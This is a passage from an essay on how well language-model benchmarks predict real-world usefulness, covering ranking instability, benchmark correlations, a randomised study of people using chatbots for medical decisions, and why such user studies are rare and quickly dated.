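Hardt's own reservations are the best reply to his argument. The image models he describes all trained on the same data, but language models train on huge collections of internet text, and outsiders don't know which models have seen material like the test. Hardt compares the problem to a worse student who crammed harder for the exam. His remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test by training it further on the same task-specific data. But outside evaluators often can't train commercial models.

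He also says that the stability of the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A is ahead, with places of 1, 1 and 2 against B's 2, 2 and 1. Two weak models then join the ranking, coming last on the first two tasks but beating A on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4 while B's stay the same, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

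Errors also don't always fall at random. The arithmetic in favour of noisy labels assumes that a wrong answer key is equally likely to hurt any model. A filter that selects questions the leading models fail breaks this assumption, and so does a verifier that favours models which have memorised the original code. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark revision that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. Such a jump is most likely when scores are close, because a few faulty questions can then decide the order. Leading models often have close scores on popular benchmarks, and they are the ones buyers most want to compare.

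Even correlated benchmarks can often rank models differently. Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two tests with that correlation will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 27% of the time. His collection ranged from models with under a billion parameters to ones with more than 140 billion, and most tests can tell those apart. Opposite rankings would be more common among models of similar strength.

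If a law benchmark and a trivia quiz rank models identically, a designer can use the quiz and avoid paying lawyers, but the law benchmark then provides no information about legal skill beyond what the quiz already gave. Using the quiz as a substitute works best for sorting a wide range of models by general strength. The case for it is much weaker when choosing between close rivals or comparing a particular skill, and it can't establish that the top model is good enough to use.

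### Results outside the benchmark

The most direct check is to see what happens when people use the models. METR did this for code by asking maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed the tests. The largest gap between test results and results in use comes from a randomised study in medicine, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, led the study with Rebecca Payne and other colleagues.

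In the study, researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine.

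| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the medical knowledge, but their conversations with users often failed to convey it. Users often left out details that a doctor would have asked about. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition among several others, and the user failed to pick it out.

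A medical exam question avoids these problems because its author has already selected the relevant symptoms and written them down clearly. Bean, Payne and colleagues found that neither standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. The exam questions had the medical content they needed but left out the patient, so having better doctors write them would not have helped.

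Nearly all of the shortfall in naming a condition arose in the interaction between the model and the user. But the models alone were wrong almost half the time about the course of action, so even perfect communication would have left many people with bad advice.

The study is a limited guide to real patients because its participants weren't ill, and someone in pain can say where it hurts better than someone working from a written description. The models date from 2024, and newer models' questions to users may be better. With only three models, the study could show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good result for users, but it couldn't measure how closely the two are related. Researchers would need to test many models to find out whether one that scores ten points higher helps users more.

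#### Why such studies are rare

Bean's review found that few benchmark papers compare scores with results from a more realistic setting. One reason is that these comparisons require many people. Suppose one chatbot helps 40% of users make the right decision and another helps 45%. If each person handles one case, researchers need about 1,500 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing five models would take more than 7,000 people, while a laboratory can run the same models on 1,500 exam questions without recruiting anyone.

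The outcome may also be slow or hard to judge. A researcher can check a diagnosis in an invented case immediately, because a doctor has recorded the answer. It takes months to find out whether real patients recovered sooner, and their recovery depends on much besides the advice. The necessary records usually belong to hospitals or companies, which have to protect their patients and customers and may not want to publish a bad result.

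By the time the results appear, newer models may have replaced the ones in the study. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 22 findings as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 17 as weakened. Most of the expired findings were about mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as inventing references. In a 2023 test, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any.

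Queen and Zou could repeat these experiments easily because they mainly had to run new models. Researchers running a trial with human users have to recruit new people each time, since those who have already seen the cases may remember them. They could still make repetition easier by keeping the cases, recruitment rules and scoring fixed and adding a new group for each major model. After ten or fifteen models, they could check whether the models' exam scores had predicted the users' results.
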